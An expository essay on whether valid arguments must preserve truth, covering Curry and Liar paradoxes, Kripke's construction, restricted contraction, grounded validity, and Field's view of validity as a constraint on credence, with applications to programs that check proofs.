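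Some axioms of gap theories are also not true according to the theories themselves. One is "if L is true, then L", which says that if L is true, then L is not true. In classical logic this is equivalent to "L is not true", which gap theories classify as not true. Field calls this feature of gap theories a "gross defect". Anyone who agrees with him can blame the theory rather than the definition of validity, which somewhat weakens the example as an objection to that definition.

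Some theorists introduce a stricter notion than truth, often called supertruth, and could say that valid arguments preserve it. Field replies that the same problem arises with a sentence such as "if this sentence is supertrue, then 0 = 1".

### Modus ponens

A defender of the definition might be willing to give up the argument from K to 0 = 1, since it is peculiar, but modus ponens is harder to give up. Beall shows in *Non-detachable Validity and Deflationism* that the claim that modus ponens always preserves truth leads to absurdity in many logics that keep the truth schema.

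To say that modus ponens preserves truth is to say that if "A" and "if A then B" are both true, then "B" is true. The truth schema lets us drop the references to truth, leaving "if A and (if A then B), then B". Put "K is true" for A and "0 = 1" for B:

1. If (K is true) and (if K is true, then 0 = 1), then 0 = 1. (Modus ponens preserves truth)
2. If (K is true) and (K is true), then 0 = 1. (From 1, by the truth schema, because the conditional in brackets is K)
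3. If K is true, then 0 = 1. (From 2, because "A and A" amounts to A)
4. K is true. (From 3, by the truth schema)
5. 0 = 1. (From 3 and 4, by modus ponens)

This proof never uses conditional proof, so it also applies to theorists who have given up that rule. But it requires that we can swap equivalent sentences inside a conditional, and line 3 relies on a form of contraction. Anyone who accepts these steps and wants to keep using modus ponens has to avoid asserting that it always preserves truth.

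In Łukasiewicz's logic, for example, modus ponens is valid, because B has the value 1 whenever A and "if A then B" both do. But line 1 has only the value ½. Both bracketed sentences have the value ½, and so does their conjunction, since a conjunction takes the lower of its two parts' values.

Beall concludes more generally that there is no valid argument from "this argument is valid and its premises are true" to "its conclusion is true". This is surprising, because that is how one would expect to use the information that an argument is valid. In an everyday case you can still reach the conclusion by going through the argument yourself. But if Beall is right, no single principle takes you from validity and true premises to a true conclusion in every case. Beall suggests that a hierarchy of notions of validity might restore something close to such a principle.

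Field and Beall both refuse to assert that all valid arguments preserve truth. Murzi and Shapiro explain that Field, who rejects excluded middle, can reject the claim that a particular valid argument preserves truth without accepting that it fails to. Beall does accept that some valid arguments fail to preserve truth, including the one from K and "if K then 0 = 1" to 0 = 1, but this doesn't commit him to a valid argument with true premises and a false conclusion.

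### Where the definition still works

None of this affects the argument about whales. In *What is Logical Validity?*, Field says that validity and necessary truth-preservation coincide for ordinary sentences, and calls this "good news" for the definition. For these sentences, "A is true" and A are interchangeable, and an argument is valid exactly when the matching conditional is. Field doesn't specify which sentences are ordinary, and sets aside vague words such as "bald", which may cause other exceptions.

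The exceptions that come from the paradoxes involve what Field calls "ungrounded" uses of "true". The idea goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, who in 1975 described a way of building a truth predicate in stages. We start with sentences that don't use the word "true", such as "snow is white". Once we know whether snow is white, we can settle whether "snow is white" is true, then whether "'snow is white' is true" is true, and so on. A sentence is ungrounded if this process never reaches it. The process can't settle L without first settling L, and the same goes for K. "This sentence is true" is also ungrounded, although it leads to no contradiction.

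If a theory is consistent, nobody using it could ever establish K or have good reason to believe it. So modus ponens fails to preserve truth only for premises that no one is in a position to assert. Field concludes that the rule still preserves truth "when it matters", which seems enough to justify using it. He considers defining validity this way, but finds the phrase too vague. A theory also could not prove that its own rules meet this standard, for reasons connected with Gödel's work on consistency.

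### Steps that mention their own correctness

People rarely utter Curry sentences outside philosophy, but a program that checks reasoning has to deal with whatever text it receives. A language can express a Curry sentence if it has names for its own sentences, a predicate that obeys the truth schema, and the word "if". A checker's language could easily have all three. Steps have numbers, which serve as names. If "step 4 is correct" means that what step 4 states is true, then "correct" is a truth predicate. So someone can write:

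Step 7. If step 7 is correct, then 0 = 1.

A checker that applies the usual rules to this step can derive 0 = 1 in six lines. Less obvious sentences can cause the same problem. Suppose an answer contains several correct statements and ends with "If everything in this answer is correct, then so is everything in the next one". Since the other statements are correct, everything in the answer is correct if and only if the last sentence is. The last sentence is therefore a Curry sentence, and the same rules prove that the next answer is correct, whatever it contains.

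A rule against steps that mention their own number would exclude step 7, but some paradoxes arise without a sentence that names itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. Neither remark refers to itself, but together they produce a contradiction, as L does. Two AI agents that review each other's reports could produce the same kind of contradiction.

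Self-reference can also come about by accident. The same entry describes someone who writes "The only sentence on the blackboard in room 101 is not true" without realising that they are in room 101. In a proof, the equivalent might be this:

At least one step in this proof is not correct.

If some other step is wrong, this one is true. If all the other steps are correct, it is correct if and only if it isn't. A checker can't tell from the wording alone whether the sentence is paradoxical, and has to assess the rest of the proof first.

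A stricter rule would let "correct" apply only to earlier steps in a single ordered list. This works because each use of the word then depends only on steps already settled, much as in Tarski's separation of languages. But no step can then apply "correct" to every step in the proof, including itself, and a checker that follows the rule can't assess its own latest verdict.

Alternatively, "correct" could mean only that a particular program accepts the step. If the program accepts the step "The program does not accept this step", it has accepted a falsehood. If it doesn't accept the step, it has failed to accept a truth. Neither outcome is a contradiction, because "the program accepts A" doesn't have to obey the truth schema. But for the same reason, inferring A from "the program accepts A" requires a further reason to trust the program.

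## Weaker links between validity and truth

Anyone who still wants to say that valid arguments preserve truth has to limit what "true" applies to, change the logic, or claim something weaker about valid arguments. Each of these concessions has a drawback for a program that checks inferences.

### A truth predicate for each language

Tarski's separation of languages can have any number of levels. Adding a predicate "true₀" for the sentences of a language that has no truth predicate, such as the language of arithmetic, creates a larger language. The sentences of this larger language need a further predicate "true₁", and so on. Each predicate obeys the truth schema only for sentences whose own truth predicates have lower numbers.

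Curry's proof now fails. Let K₀ be the sentence "If K₀ is true₀, then 0 = 1". K₀ contains "true₀", so "true₀" doesn't apply to it. The "if" part of K₀ is therefore false, which in classical logic makes the whole conditional true, so K₀ is true₁. We still can't derive 0 = 1, because the truth schema for "true₀" doesn't cover K₀ and so doesn't let us infer "K₀ is true₀" from K₀.

We can also say, one level at a time, that valid arguments preserve truth. The next language up from arithmetic can harmlessly include the sentence "Valid arguments in the language of arithmetic preserve truth₀." But no language in the series can express this about all its own arguments, and no sentence at any level covers every level. A program that reports in one of these languages can certify reasoning at the levels below, but something at a higher level has to certify the program's own reasoning.

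Fixed levels also don't suit speakers who talk about each other. In an example from Kripke's 1975 paper, John Dean says that everything Richard Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each man's "false" would need a higher level than any the other uses, which is impossible. Yet the remarks need not be paradoxical. If Nixon has also said, correctly, that there was a burglary, then Dean's remark is false.

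### Kripke's stages

Kripke's construction has one truth predicate and lets each sentence find its own level. Keep two lists, one of true sentences and one of false ones, both empty at the start. At each stage, evaluate every sentence using the current lists, and then add the results to the lists. "A is true" counts as true if A is on the true list, false if A is on the false list, and undecided otherwise. "Not" turns true into false and false into true, and leaves undecided sentences undecided. The first stages look like this:

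| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: Snow is white | true | true | true |
| B: A is true | undecided | true | true |
| C: B is not true | undecided | undecided | false |
| T: T is true | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| L: L is not true | undecided | undecided | undecided |

A goes on the true list at stage 0, which settles B at stage 1, and B settles C at stage 2. The truth-teller T and the Liar sentence L are both ungrounded, so neither is ever settled.

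Dean's and Nixon's remarks about each other both get truth values here. Nixon's remark about the burglary is true at stage 0. That makes Dean's remark false at stage 1, since not everything Nixon said is false. If Dean said nothing else about Watergate, Nixon's remark about Dean is true at stage 2.

Eventually a stage adds nothing new, and Kripke calls the result a fixed point. At a fixed point, A and "A is true" always have the same status, which is most of what we wanted from the truth schema. You can reach other fixed points by putting sentences on the lists at the start. The truth-teller, T, can have either value, because it stays on whichever list you put it on at every stage. The Liar, L, can have neither, because it comes out false if you put it on the true list and true if you put it on the false list.

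A program can run this procedure on a finite set of log entries that make claims about one another, provided it can already settle the entries that don't use "true". Every stage either settles at least one new entry or ends the process, so 1,000 entries need no more than about 1,000 stages. The program can't run the procedure on the whole language of arithmetic, because at stage 0 it would have to sort all the truths of arithmetic from the falsehoods, which no program can do.

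The construction also doesn't let us assert, in the language itself, that valid arguments preserve truth. The argument "L, therefore L" never leads from a sentence on the true list to one that isn't. But Kripke's version treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B", so "if L is true, then L is true" is undecided because both its parts are undecided. The general claim that all valid arguments preserve truth therefore has an undecided instance and is itself undecided. We can see that L isn't on the true list, but to state this in the language we would have to assert L. We have to use a different language to describe the result, and Kripke accepted that this might be a weakness.

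### Counting the uses of a premise

Murzi and Shapiro's alternative keeps the truth schema and restricts contraction, the rule that a premise used twice need be counted only once. This restriction blocks a step in Beall's proof that modus ponens can't always preserve truth. The step shortens "if (K is true) and (K is true), then 0 = 1" to "if K is true, then 0 = 1".

Without contraction, there are two ways to combine premises. Suppose you have one coin, and a coffee and a tea cost one coin each. You can buy whichever you choose, but not both. In these logics, ordinary "and" means that you can have whichever part you choose. A stronger conjunction called fusion, written ⊗, requires enough for both parts at once. So K entails "K and K" but not K ⊗ K.

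Murzi and Shapiro argue that the case against truth-preservation depends on combining the premises in the wrong way. If we use fusion, the claim that modus ponens preserves truth becomes:

If (A is true) ⊗ ("if A then B" is true), then B is true.

With K for A and "0 = 1" for B, this gives "if (K is true) ⊗ (K is true), then 0 = 1". We can't shorten it to "if K is true, then 0 = 1", because one use of "K is true" doesn't supply the two that the conditional requires. The ordinary Curry derivation also uses its supposition twice, so they can keep conditional proof as well.

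Truth-preservation is usually stated as a general principle: if all the premises of a valid argument are true, then so is its conclusion. But the usual "all" works like a long string of ordinary "and"s. Murzi and Shapiro explain in a note that the principle with "all" therefore doesn't follow from the version that joins the premises with fusion. They report that Field thinks this failure is obvious. So they can defend truth-preservation for each valid argument, but to state it in the familiar general way for arguments with several premises, they need a different kind of "all".

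It is also hard to believe that contraction fails. Beall and Murzi (2011), in *Two flavors of Curry's paradox*, describe the worry that if we are reasoning about a situation in which A is true, it shouldn't matter how often we use A. They reply that this worry assumes validity is something like truth-preservation in all situations, and that it loses its force if we think of premises as resources for building proofs. This reply is awkward for anyone who wants to restrict contraction to save truth-preservation, because the best reason to expect contraction to fail comes from a different account of validity.

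A program can easily count how often a proof uses each supposition. It doesn't need to count uses of proved theorems, since it could prove them again each time. But ordinary mathematical proofs use suppositions repeatedly, and Beall and Murzi quote the logician John Slaney's observation that contraction is involved not only in the paradoxes but also in Cantor's theorem, which says that every set has more subsets than members. One could let the program use contraction where it is safe, but as Beall and Murzi point out, a solution to the paradoxes should explain why those uses are safe and others aren't.

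Other logicians keep contraction and give up the rule that lets us chain arguments together. On David Ripley's theory, K is provable and 0 = 1 follows from K, but 0 = 1 isn't provable. This seems worse for a program, because long proofs work by proving lemmas and then using them. Thomas Hofweber objects that we could restore chaining in mathematics only by assuming that we are working in a consistent context, and that chaining with an extra premise is a different rule.

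### A paradox about validity itself

Beall and Murzi's main argument for restricting contraction is a version of Curry's paradox that uses neither "if" nor "true". According to Murzi and Shapiro, the earliest known example is in the work of the 16th-century writer Jean de Celaya. Let V be this sentence:

The argument from V to 0 = 1 is valid.

The paradox needs two rules about the word "valid". Validity proof lets you assert that the argument from A to B is valid once you have derived B from A. Validity detachment lets you infer B from A together with the claim that the argument from A to B is valid. Both look like things we do whenever we talk about validity. But they let us prove that 0 = 1:

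1. V. (Supposition)
2. The argument from V to 0 = 1 is valid. (From 1, because this sentence is V)
3. 0 = 1. (From 1 and 2, by validity detachment and contraction)
4. The argument from V to 0 = 1 is valid. (From 1 to 3, by validity proof)
5. V. (From 4, because the sentence on line 4 is V)
6. 0 = 1. (From 4 and 5, by validity detachment)

The six lines match those of the ordinary Curry derivation, with validity proof in place of conditional proof. Field and others solve the ordinary paradox by giving up conditional proof. The corresponding solution here would be to accept that 0 = 1 follows from V but refuse to call the argument valid. Beall and Murzi think this is hardly an option if "valid" is supposed to express what follows from what.

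Beall and Murzi consider separating levels of validity, so that "valid₁" applies only to arguments that don't contain "valid₁". But many of the theorists they address adopted unusual logics to avoid levels of truth, and Beall and Murzi think two such similar paradoxes call for the same solution. They conclude that theorists who already respond to Curry's paradox by changing the logic should revise its structural rules, such as contraction, which concern premises in general and not any particular word. They present this as the most natural option for such theorists and don't claim to have shown that it works.

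### Field's reply

In 2017 Field, in *Disarming a Paradox of Validity*, answered that no single reading of "valid" makes both rules appealing. Several of the readings he considers reject at least one of them:

| What "valid" means | Validity proof | Validity detachment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provable in pure first-order logic | fails | fails |
| Provable in the mathematical theory we reason in | holds | fails |
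| Provable in a weaker theory, which ours can prove sound | fails | holds |
| Necessarily truth-preserving, for those who give up conditional proof | fails | holds |

On the first reading, the rules fail because facts about provability belong to arithmetic, which pure logic doesn't include. On the second, detachment would let our theory prove that whatever it proves is so, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if the theory is consistent. On the third, we can prove things that the weaker theory can't, so deriving B from A doesn't show that the argument is "valid". Field likes this option because he thinks our informal reasoning is too complicated for us to recognise any exact description of it as correct. Any notion of validity we can define and recognise will then describe only part of how we reason.

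The fourth reading reduces the new paradox to the paradoxes of truth. If validity is defined in terms of truth, any solution to those will also deal with V.

Field also finds a gap in Beall and Murzi's case for detachment. They support it with the principle that we can establish that the argument from A to B is valid exactly when B follows from A, which they compare to the truth schema. The principle applies only once we have established that an argument is valid. On line 2 of the proof we have only supposed that the argument is valid, so the principle doesn't justify the step to line 3. Someone could therefore accept the principle and reject the proof.

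This is a good reply to the claim that the paradox forces us to change the structural rules, but it is weaker as an account of what we ordinarily mean by "valid". A defender of the two rules can say that validity isn't provability in any particular theory. If you accept a theory, you should also accept that what it proves is true, even though the theory can't prove this. But that doesn't tell us what validity is, and Field's challenge was to find a reading on which both rules hold.

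### Grounded validity

Field wondered whether a construction like Kripke's might provide such a reading, and Nicolai and Rossi have since built one. It sorts arguments in stages, as Kripke's sorts sentences. It starts with arguments that have a true conclusion or a false premise, provided that sentence doesn't use the word "valid". Each stage applies the classical rules for getting new arguments from old ones, and allows "the argument from A to B is valid" as a conclusion once the argument from A to B has been reached. The arguments eventually reached are the groundedly valid ones.

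For example, the argument from "grass is green" to "snow is white" is included at the start because snow is white. At the next stage we can assert that this argument is valid, and at later stages we can make claims about that assertion. V is never included, because we would first have to settle the argument from V to 0 = 1, which would require settling V.

Validity proof holds without restriction. Detachment holds in a limited form. If you have established both A and that the argument from A to B is valid, you may conclude B. It doesn't apply to claims you have only supposed. Contraction and chaining still hold, but the rule that every sentence follows from itself fails. "V, therefore V" isn't groundedly valid, so the proof above fails at line 2, which gets V's content from the supposition of V.

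This shows that versions of the two rules can hold together on one reading of "valid", though these versions do not include the full detachment rule that Beall and Murzi used. But the reading is strange, because every groundedly valid argument has either a conclusion that the construction establishes or a premise that it refutes. If we start from facts about animals, "all whales breathe air, all mammals breathe air, so all whales are mammals" counts as valid because whales are mammals. A program that tested for grounded validity would need information about whether the premises and conclusion were true before it could pass the argument, which defeats much of the purpose of checking an inference. Even sympathetic philosophers have offered grounded validity as a coherent notion without recommending that we adopt it.

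### Leaving out the problematic premises

A more modest option is to keep an ordinary notion of validity and claim only that valid arguments preserve truth when their premises are unproblematic. This claim develops Field's remark that modus ponens preserves truth "when it matters".

Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic shows how the restriction works. We can count a premise as unproblematic if it has the value 1 or 0. When all the premises of a valid argument have the value 1, so does its conclusion, and the conditional "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true" has the value 1. If some premise has the value 0, the "if" part has the value 0, and the conditional again has the value 1. The conditional can have a value below 1 only if a premise has the value ½, as K does. We can therefore assert the restricted claim for every valid argument in this logic, including modus ponens.

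A program that checks ordinary mathematics loses almost nothing under this restriction. It can reject premises that contain words such as "true" or "correct" applied to sentences in the same language, which it can detect by checking the symbols. In general prose, the wording alone may not show whether a premise is problematic. A program could instead run Kripke's stages on the document and apply the principle only to premises that they settle, with no guarantee about the rest.

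The program also can't freely use the word "problematic" in its own language. Let R be the sentence "R is not true, or R is problematic". If R is unproblematic, it is true or false, and it amounts to "R is not true", which is the Liar again. If R is problematic, its second part is true, so R is true and therefore not problematic. Philosophers call this a revenge paradox, because the word that was supposed to solve the original paradox produces a new one. The restricted principle is safe if we state it in a separate metalanguage, but that reintroduces Tarski's levels.

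### Rules that usually preserve truth

Hofweber proposes that we stop looking for rules without exceptions. "Dogs have four legs" is what philosophers call a generic statement, and it is true even though some dogs have three. Båve, in *Validity as Truth-Conduciveness*, reports Hofweber's view that a rule is valid if "instances of this rule preserve truth" is true when read as a generic statement. Both modus ponens and the step from A to "A is true" can then be valid. The paradoxes are exceptions to one or the other, and we don't have to decide which.

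Båve agrees that we should allow exceptions but thinks generic statements are too irregular to define validity. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true although few mosquitoes do, while "books are paperbacks" seems false although most are. So a rule could be valid in Hofweber's sense even if most of its instances failed to preserve truth.

Båve's replacement is truth-conduciveness, a notion borrowed from theories of knowledge. Perception is truth-conducive because things are usually as they look. A rule of inference is truth-conducive if almost all its instances necessarily preserve truth. Because a rule has infinitely many instances, Båve suggests defining "almost all" by fixing a vocabulary, a grammar and a maximum length, so that the instances can be counted. The next step is to check whether the result stays the same under other reasonable choices.

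One reason to accept rules with exceptions is that there seems to be no better option. Theories that insist on rules without exceptions have to restrict either classical logic or the truth schema, and Båve argues that the restrictions are complicated or arbitrary. For instance, Vann McGee proved that there are infinitely many ways to keep as many instances of the truth schema as consistency allows, with no principled reason to prefer one. Båve conjectures that no such theory will ever be good enough for us to be justified in believing it, but admits that this is a guess based on past failures. Another reason is that people keep using modus ponens and the truth schema after they learn about the Liar, and it would be odd to call them irrational.

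Truth-conduciveness is a property of rules, and an argument can follow a valid rule and still be bad. This changes what a program's approval of a proof means. On the standard definition, a proof with true premises and only valid steps has a true conclusion, however many steps it has. A high success rate doesn't guarantee this. If each step independently had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a proof with 17 million steps would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of containing no failures.

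Båve could fairly reply that the known exceptions involve peculiar sentences like K, and that there is no reason to expect any in a proof about prime numbers. But then the reason to trust the proof is that it contains no such sentences, and the rule's general success rate adds little. The rate is even less helpful when someone has searched for exceptions to get an argument past a checker.

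## Validity as a constraint on belief

Field himself proposes to leave "valid" undefined and describe what people do when they call an argument valid, much as we explain "not" and "and" by their use. According to *What is Logical Validity?*, to regard an argument as valid is, in large part, to accept a ban on fully believing its premises without fully believing its conclusion. The ban must come from the argument's form, so it also applies to every other argument of that form.

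A person breaks the ban if they believe that all whales are mammals and that all mammals breathe air, but don't believe that all whales breathe air. They can comply by adding the missing belief or dropping one of the others. The ban applies to combinations of beliefs, so it leaves open the choice Harman described between accepting a conclusion and giving up a premise.

The proposal also gives rival logicians something to disagree about. In Marshall's interview with Field, the example is disjunctive syllogism, which Timothy Williamson accepts and Graham Priest rejects. Williamson holds that good reasoning has to respect the rule, and Priest doesn't. Asking them whether the rule preserves truth doesn't separate them cleanly, because Priest accepts some contradictions and says both that it always preserves truth and that it sometimes doesn't. The Curry sentence K also causes less trouble. If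 you call the argument from K to 0 = 1 valid, you commit yourself only to not believing K unless you also believe that 0 = 1, and you can comply by believing neither.

### Adding up uncertainty

People are rarely certain of their premises, so Field extends the ban to credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Write Cr(A) for your credence in A. If the argument from A₁, ..., Aₙ to B is valid, your credences should satisfy this:

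Cr(B) ≥ Cr(A₁) + ... + Cr(Aₙ) − n + 1.

The rule is easier to read in terms of uncertainty, which is 1 minus credence. The conclusion's uncertainty should be at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. If you are certain of every premise, you should be certain of the conclusion, which is the original ban.

For ordinary probabilities, the rule is a theorem. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, credits Ernest Adams with first recognising its importance, and explains it with a matchbox. If A has probability 0.9 and B has probability 0.8, two matches of those lengths laid lengthwise in a box of length 1 must overlap by at least 0.7, because their lengths add up to 1.7. The overlap represents the probability that A and B are both true, so the uncertainty of "A and B" is at most 0.3, the sum of A's uncertainty (0.1) and B's (0.2). Anything that follows from A and B is at least as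 probable as "A and B", so its uncertainty is also at most 0.3. You can add further premises one at a time in the same way.

If an argument has 20 premises, each with credence 0.98, their uncertainties add up to 20 × 0.02 = 0.40, so the rule guarantees the conclusion a credence of only 0.60. With 50 such premises, the uncertainties add up to 1, so the rule allows the conclusion a credence as low as 0.

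| Premises at 0.98 | Guaranteed credence in the conclusion | Probability that all premises are true, if errors are independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.13 |

The middle column is the best that logic alone can offer. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state a theorem that if an argument needs all its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, up to a maximum of 1. This happens when no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever any of them is. Independent errors sometimes coincide, which leaves more cases with no error. But independence is an assumption about the world that the argument's validity doesn't support. Adams and Levine call an argument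 "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but we are justified in drawing its conclusion only with such an assumption.

An argument can guarantee a higher probability for its conclusion when the conclusion doesn't need every premise to be true. In an example from the same paper, a telephone survey of 1,000 people finds 629 Democrats. Suppose each report has an uncertainty of 0.02. The conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats depends on all 1,000 reports, so its probability has no guaranteed minimum above zero. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats is false only if at least 30 of the 629 reports are wrong. The expected number of wrong reports among them is at most 629 × 0.02, or about 12.6, so the probability that 30 or more are wrong is at most 12.6/30, or 0.42. The weaker conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 0.58 however the errors are related, and is almost certain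 if they are independent.

The rule also covers arguments that are valid for reasons other than their form. Edgington points out that if you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue, you should be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. In a tennis tournament, by contrast, Mary might beat John and John might beat Sue while Sue beats Mary, so the corresponding credences put no limit on how sure you should be that Mary will beat Sue. The uncertainty rule alone therefore isn't enough to identify the *logically* valid arguments, and Field also needs the requirement about form, or something like it.

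### Uncertain steps and long chains

In a long chain of reasoning written by a language model, the steps may be as doubtful as the premises. You can treat a doubtful step as another premise. If the text moves from A to B and you aren't sure that B follows, you can add the premise "if A then B", which here means only that it is not the case that A is true and B is false. B then follows by modus ponens, and you add your uncertainty about the step to your uncertainty about A. If your credence is 0.95 in A and 0.97 in the added premise, your credence in B should be at least 0.92.

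This guarantee weakens quickly as chains get longer. Even if you are certain of the starting premises, 100 steps with an uncertainty of 0.01 each guarantee nothing about the conclusion. A guaranteed credence of 0.9 after 1,000 steps requires an average uncertainty of at most 0.0001 per step. Only steps that the conclusion depends on count, so a program can ignore digressions and abandoned attempts. If the uncertainties in one derivation add up to 0.4 and those in a second derivation of the same conclusion add up to 0.3, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 0.3, which the second derivation guarantees by itself. Multiplying the two figures to get 0.12 would require the derivations to fail independently.

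What a step's score measures also matters. Suppose each score is the probability that a step's result is true given that everything before it is true. The probability that all the results are true is then the product of the scores, whether or not the errors are independent. For twenty steps scored at 0.98, that is about 0.67. But if each score is the probability that a step is correct considered on its own, multiplying the scores assumes independence. Without that assumption, the probability that all twenty steps are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 0.60.

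A formal proof can have millions of steps without losing its guarantee, because the doubts about its steps are mostly a single doubt about whether the kernel accepts only valid steps. If you treat the kernel's reliability as one premise, you count that doubt once, however long the proof is. Someone who knows only that the proof passed the check can then add their uncertainty about the kernel to their uncertainty about the axioms and about whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. A chain in which each step needs a separate judgement has no single premise that covers the doubts about its steps.

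### Different logics, different limits

Field's rule doesn't settle which arguments are valid. It turns each logic's answer into limits on credence. In classical logic, A and "not A" together entail every sentence. Choose a sentence B in which you have credence 0, and the rule gives

0 ≥ Cr(A) + Cr(not A) − 1,

so your credences in A and "not A" can't add up to more than 1. Classical logic also accepts "A or not A" without premises. With n = 0, the rule requires a credence of 1 in it.

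Kleene's logic, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, keeps the first of these principles and drops the second. Priest's logic does the reverse. Field gets the following limits by adding the usual equation Cr(A or B) = Cr(A) + Cr(B) − Cr(A and B):

| Logic | Cr(A and not A) | Cr(A or not A) | Cr(A) + Cr(not A) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical | 0 | 1 | exactly 1 |
| Kleene | 0 | 0 to 1 | at most 1 |
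| Priest | 0 to 1 | 1 | at least 1 |

If we keep the truth schema, the Liar sentence L and its negation each entail the contradiction "L and not L". In Kleene's logic that contradiction has credence 0, so L and "not L" must both have credence 0 too. In Priest's logic they both have credence 1. Either way, disbelieving a sentence is no longer the same as believing its negation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that logic adds nothing to probability theory here. To follow the rule, you need credences in complicated sentences, and the natural way to work those out is from your credences in simpler ones by the laws of probability. One reply, suggested by the table, is that the standard laws of probability assume classical logic, so which laws to use depends partly on which arguments are valid. Field also has a stronger version of the rule, which covers credences conditional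 on accepting some sentences and rejecting others. He derives the added equation from it and conjectures that it yields all the reasonable laws of credence for each of these logics, which would mean that those laws depend on logic rather than make it redundant.

Disbelief needs separate treatment. Suppose you are certain that Ann is at the museum or at the concert, yet have credence 0 in each. This seems wrong, but the basic rule forbids it only with the added equation. Field adapts an idea from the logician Greg Restall, who allows an argument to have several conclusions. On Restall's view, if such an argument is valid, you shouldn't fully believe all the premises while fully disbelieving all the conclusions. Your beliefs about Ann break this rule, because "Ann is at the museum or at the concert" validly yields the two conclusions "Ann is at the museum" and "Ann is at the concert" when they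 are taken together as alternatives.

Restall's ban is too weak when there is only one conclusion, since it lets someone believe the premises and stay undecided about the conclusion. Field therefore combines the two ideas and says that, for a valid argument, the uncertainties of the premises plus the credences in the conclusions should add up to at least 1. With one conclusion, this is the original rule. If you are 90% sure that Ann is at the museum or the concert, your credences in the two conclusions should add up to at least 0.9. Some logicians of vagueness would reject this, since they allow you to be certain that Joe is bald or not bald while fully disbelieving both, because some reasonable standards count Joe as bald and others don't. On Field's account, they deny that the argument with two conclusions is valid, so their unusual credences again come from a disagreement about validity.

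### Rules for finite minds

Philosophers call a principle that links validity to what one should believe a bridge principle. John MacFarlane sorted them by three choices, which the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out:

- The principle can say what you ought to believe, what you may believe, or what you have some reason to believe.
- It can tell you to believe the conclusion, or only not to disbelieve it.
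- The "ought" can apply to the conclusion alone, to the premises and conclusion separately, or to the combination.

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 principles. The rule that Harman refuted, "if you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion", applies "ought" to the conclusion alone. John Broome noticed another odd result of this choice. Since every sentence follows from itself, the rule implies that you ought to believe whatever you already believe, however carelessly you came to believe it. Field avoids both problems by applying "ought" to the combination of beliefs.

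Another question is whether a principle linking validity to belief should cover all valid arguments or only those you know to be valid. The restricted version seems more lenient toward people with limited time. But MacFarlane objects that it would give people who knew less logic more freedom to believe what they liked, whereas we study logic partly to find out what we should have believed already.

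Field deals with clutter by observing that nobody has a credence in every sentence. If you give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, you needn't have any opinion about "the coin will land heads or there will be a war next year". The rule requires only that, if the question comes up, you don't give this sentence a credence below 50%.

Limited computing power is a harder problem. Mathematicians had good reason to think that no continuous curve could pass through every point of a square, until Giuseppe Peano constructed one. Their belief was inconsistent with principles they accepted, but it would be harsh to call them irrational. Programs face a stricter limit, because ordinary probability theory requires every logical truth to have probability 1. Field points out that a program that meets this requirement when computing probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic must also give probability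 1 to a sentence that contradicts Robinson arithmetic, a very basic theory of arithmetic.

Field concludes that we shouldn't think of a reasoner as having a complete set of probabilities. A reasoner can instead store particular limits, such as "credence in A at least 0.5", and add new ones as it proves theorems. In *What is the Normative Role of Logic?*, he also applies his rule only to obvious inferences, or alternatively to single steps from a fixed list. You then have no duty to believe the conclusion of a long proof from premises you accept, although taking the steps may give you that duty. Besides being long, a proof may depend on thinking of the right t, even though anyone can see that "everything is F" entails "t is F" for a particular t.

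In *What is Logical Validity?*, Field drops the restriction to obvious inferences and distinguishes senses of "should". Suppose you have proved a surprising theorem from axioms that a friend accepts, but the friend hasn't seen the proof. In one sense the friend shouldn't believe the theorem yet, but in the sense Field calls non-subjective, the friend should either believe it or give up an axiom. Field's rule uses the non-subjective sense, which doesn't depend on what the friend can work out. The same distinction applies when someone has serious but mistaken reasons for using a different logic.

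It also explains how one can be 97% sure of a valid step. One should, in the non-subjective sense, be certain of "if A then B" whenever B follows from A in classical logic, but 97% may be just right in a sense that allows for our fallibility. The drawback of this reply is that the non-subjective rule gives little guidance to someone deciding what to believe now, though this matters less for a program that assesses finished arguments.

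### The preface paradox

Suppose an author believes each claim in her carefully researched book. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she says in the preface that there must be one somewhere. Her beliefs can't all be true, but giving any of them up seems unreasonable. This is the preface paradox, and it threatens the idea that we should believe what follows from our beliefs, because the claims together entail that the whole book is correct.

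The graded rule removes the conflict. If the book contains 500 claims and the author has credence 0.99 in each, the uncertainties add up to 5, so the rule allows any credence in the sentence "every claim in this book is true". Likewise, in a lottery with a million tickets, you can be almost certain that any given ticket will lose and still be certain that one will win. Edgington notes that degrees of belief also explain why combining two beliefs is usually harmless but combining 500 is not.

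The original ban also holds, but only if "fully believe" means having a credence of 1. If it meant having a credence above 0.95, someone could fully believe two premises, each at 0.96, without fully believing their conclusion, which could have a credence of 0.92. But people are certain of very little, so under this definition the ban rarely applies outside logic and mathematics. In practice, we mostly have to rely on the graded rule.

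MacFarlane accepted that the author has two conflicting obligations, so whatever the author believes will be wrong in some respect. Others say that validity gives us only a reason to believe a conclusion, which other reasons can outweigh. Field's answer seems better because under it the author has done nothing wrong, but validity still limits belief. His example from physics is classical electrodynamics, which leads to absurdities when combined with accepted background assumptions. A physicist might reasonably think that each assumption was probably right without knowing which to change. Since the assumptions are jointly inconsistent, their uncertainties must add up to at least 1. With ten assumptions, the physicist could be 90% sure of each, but not 99%.

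### Why obey the ban?

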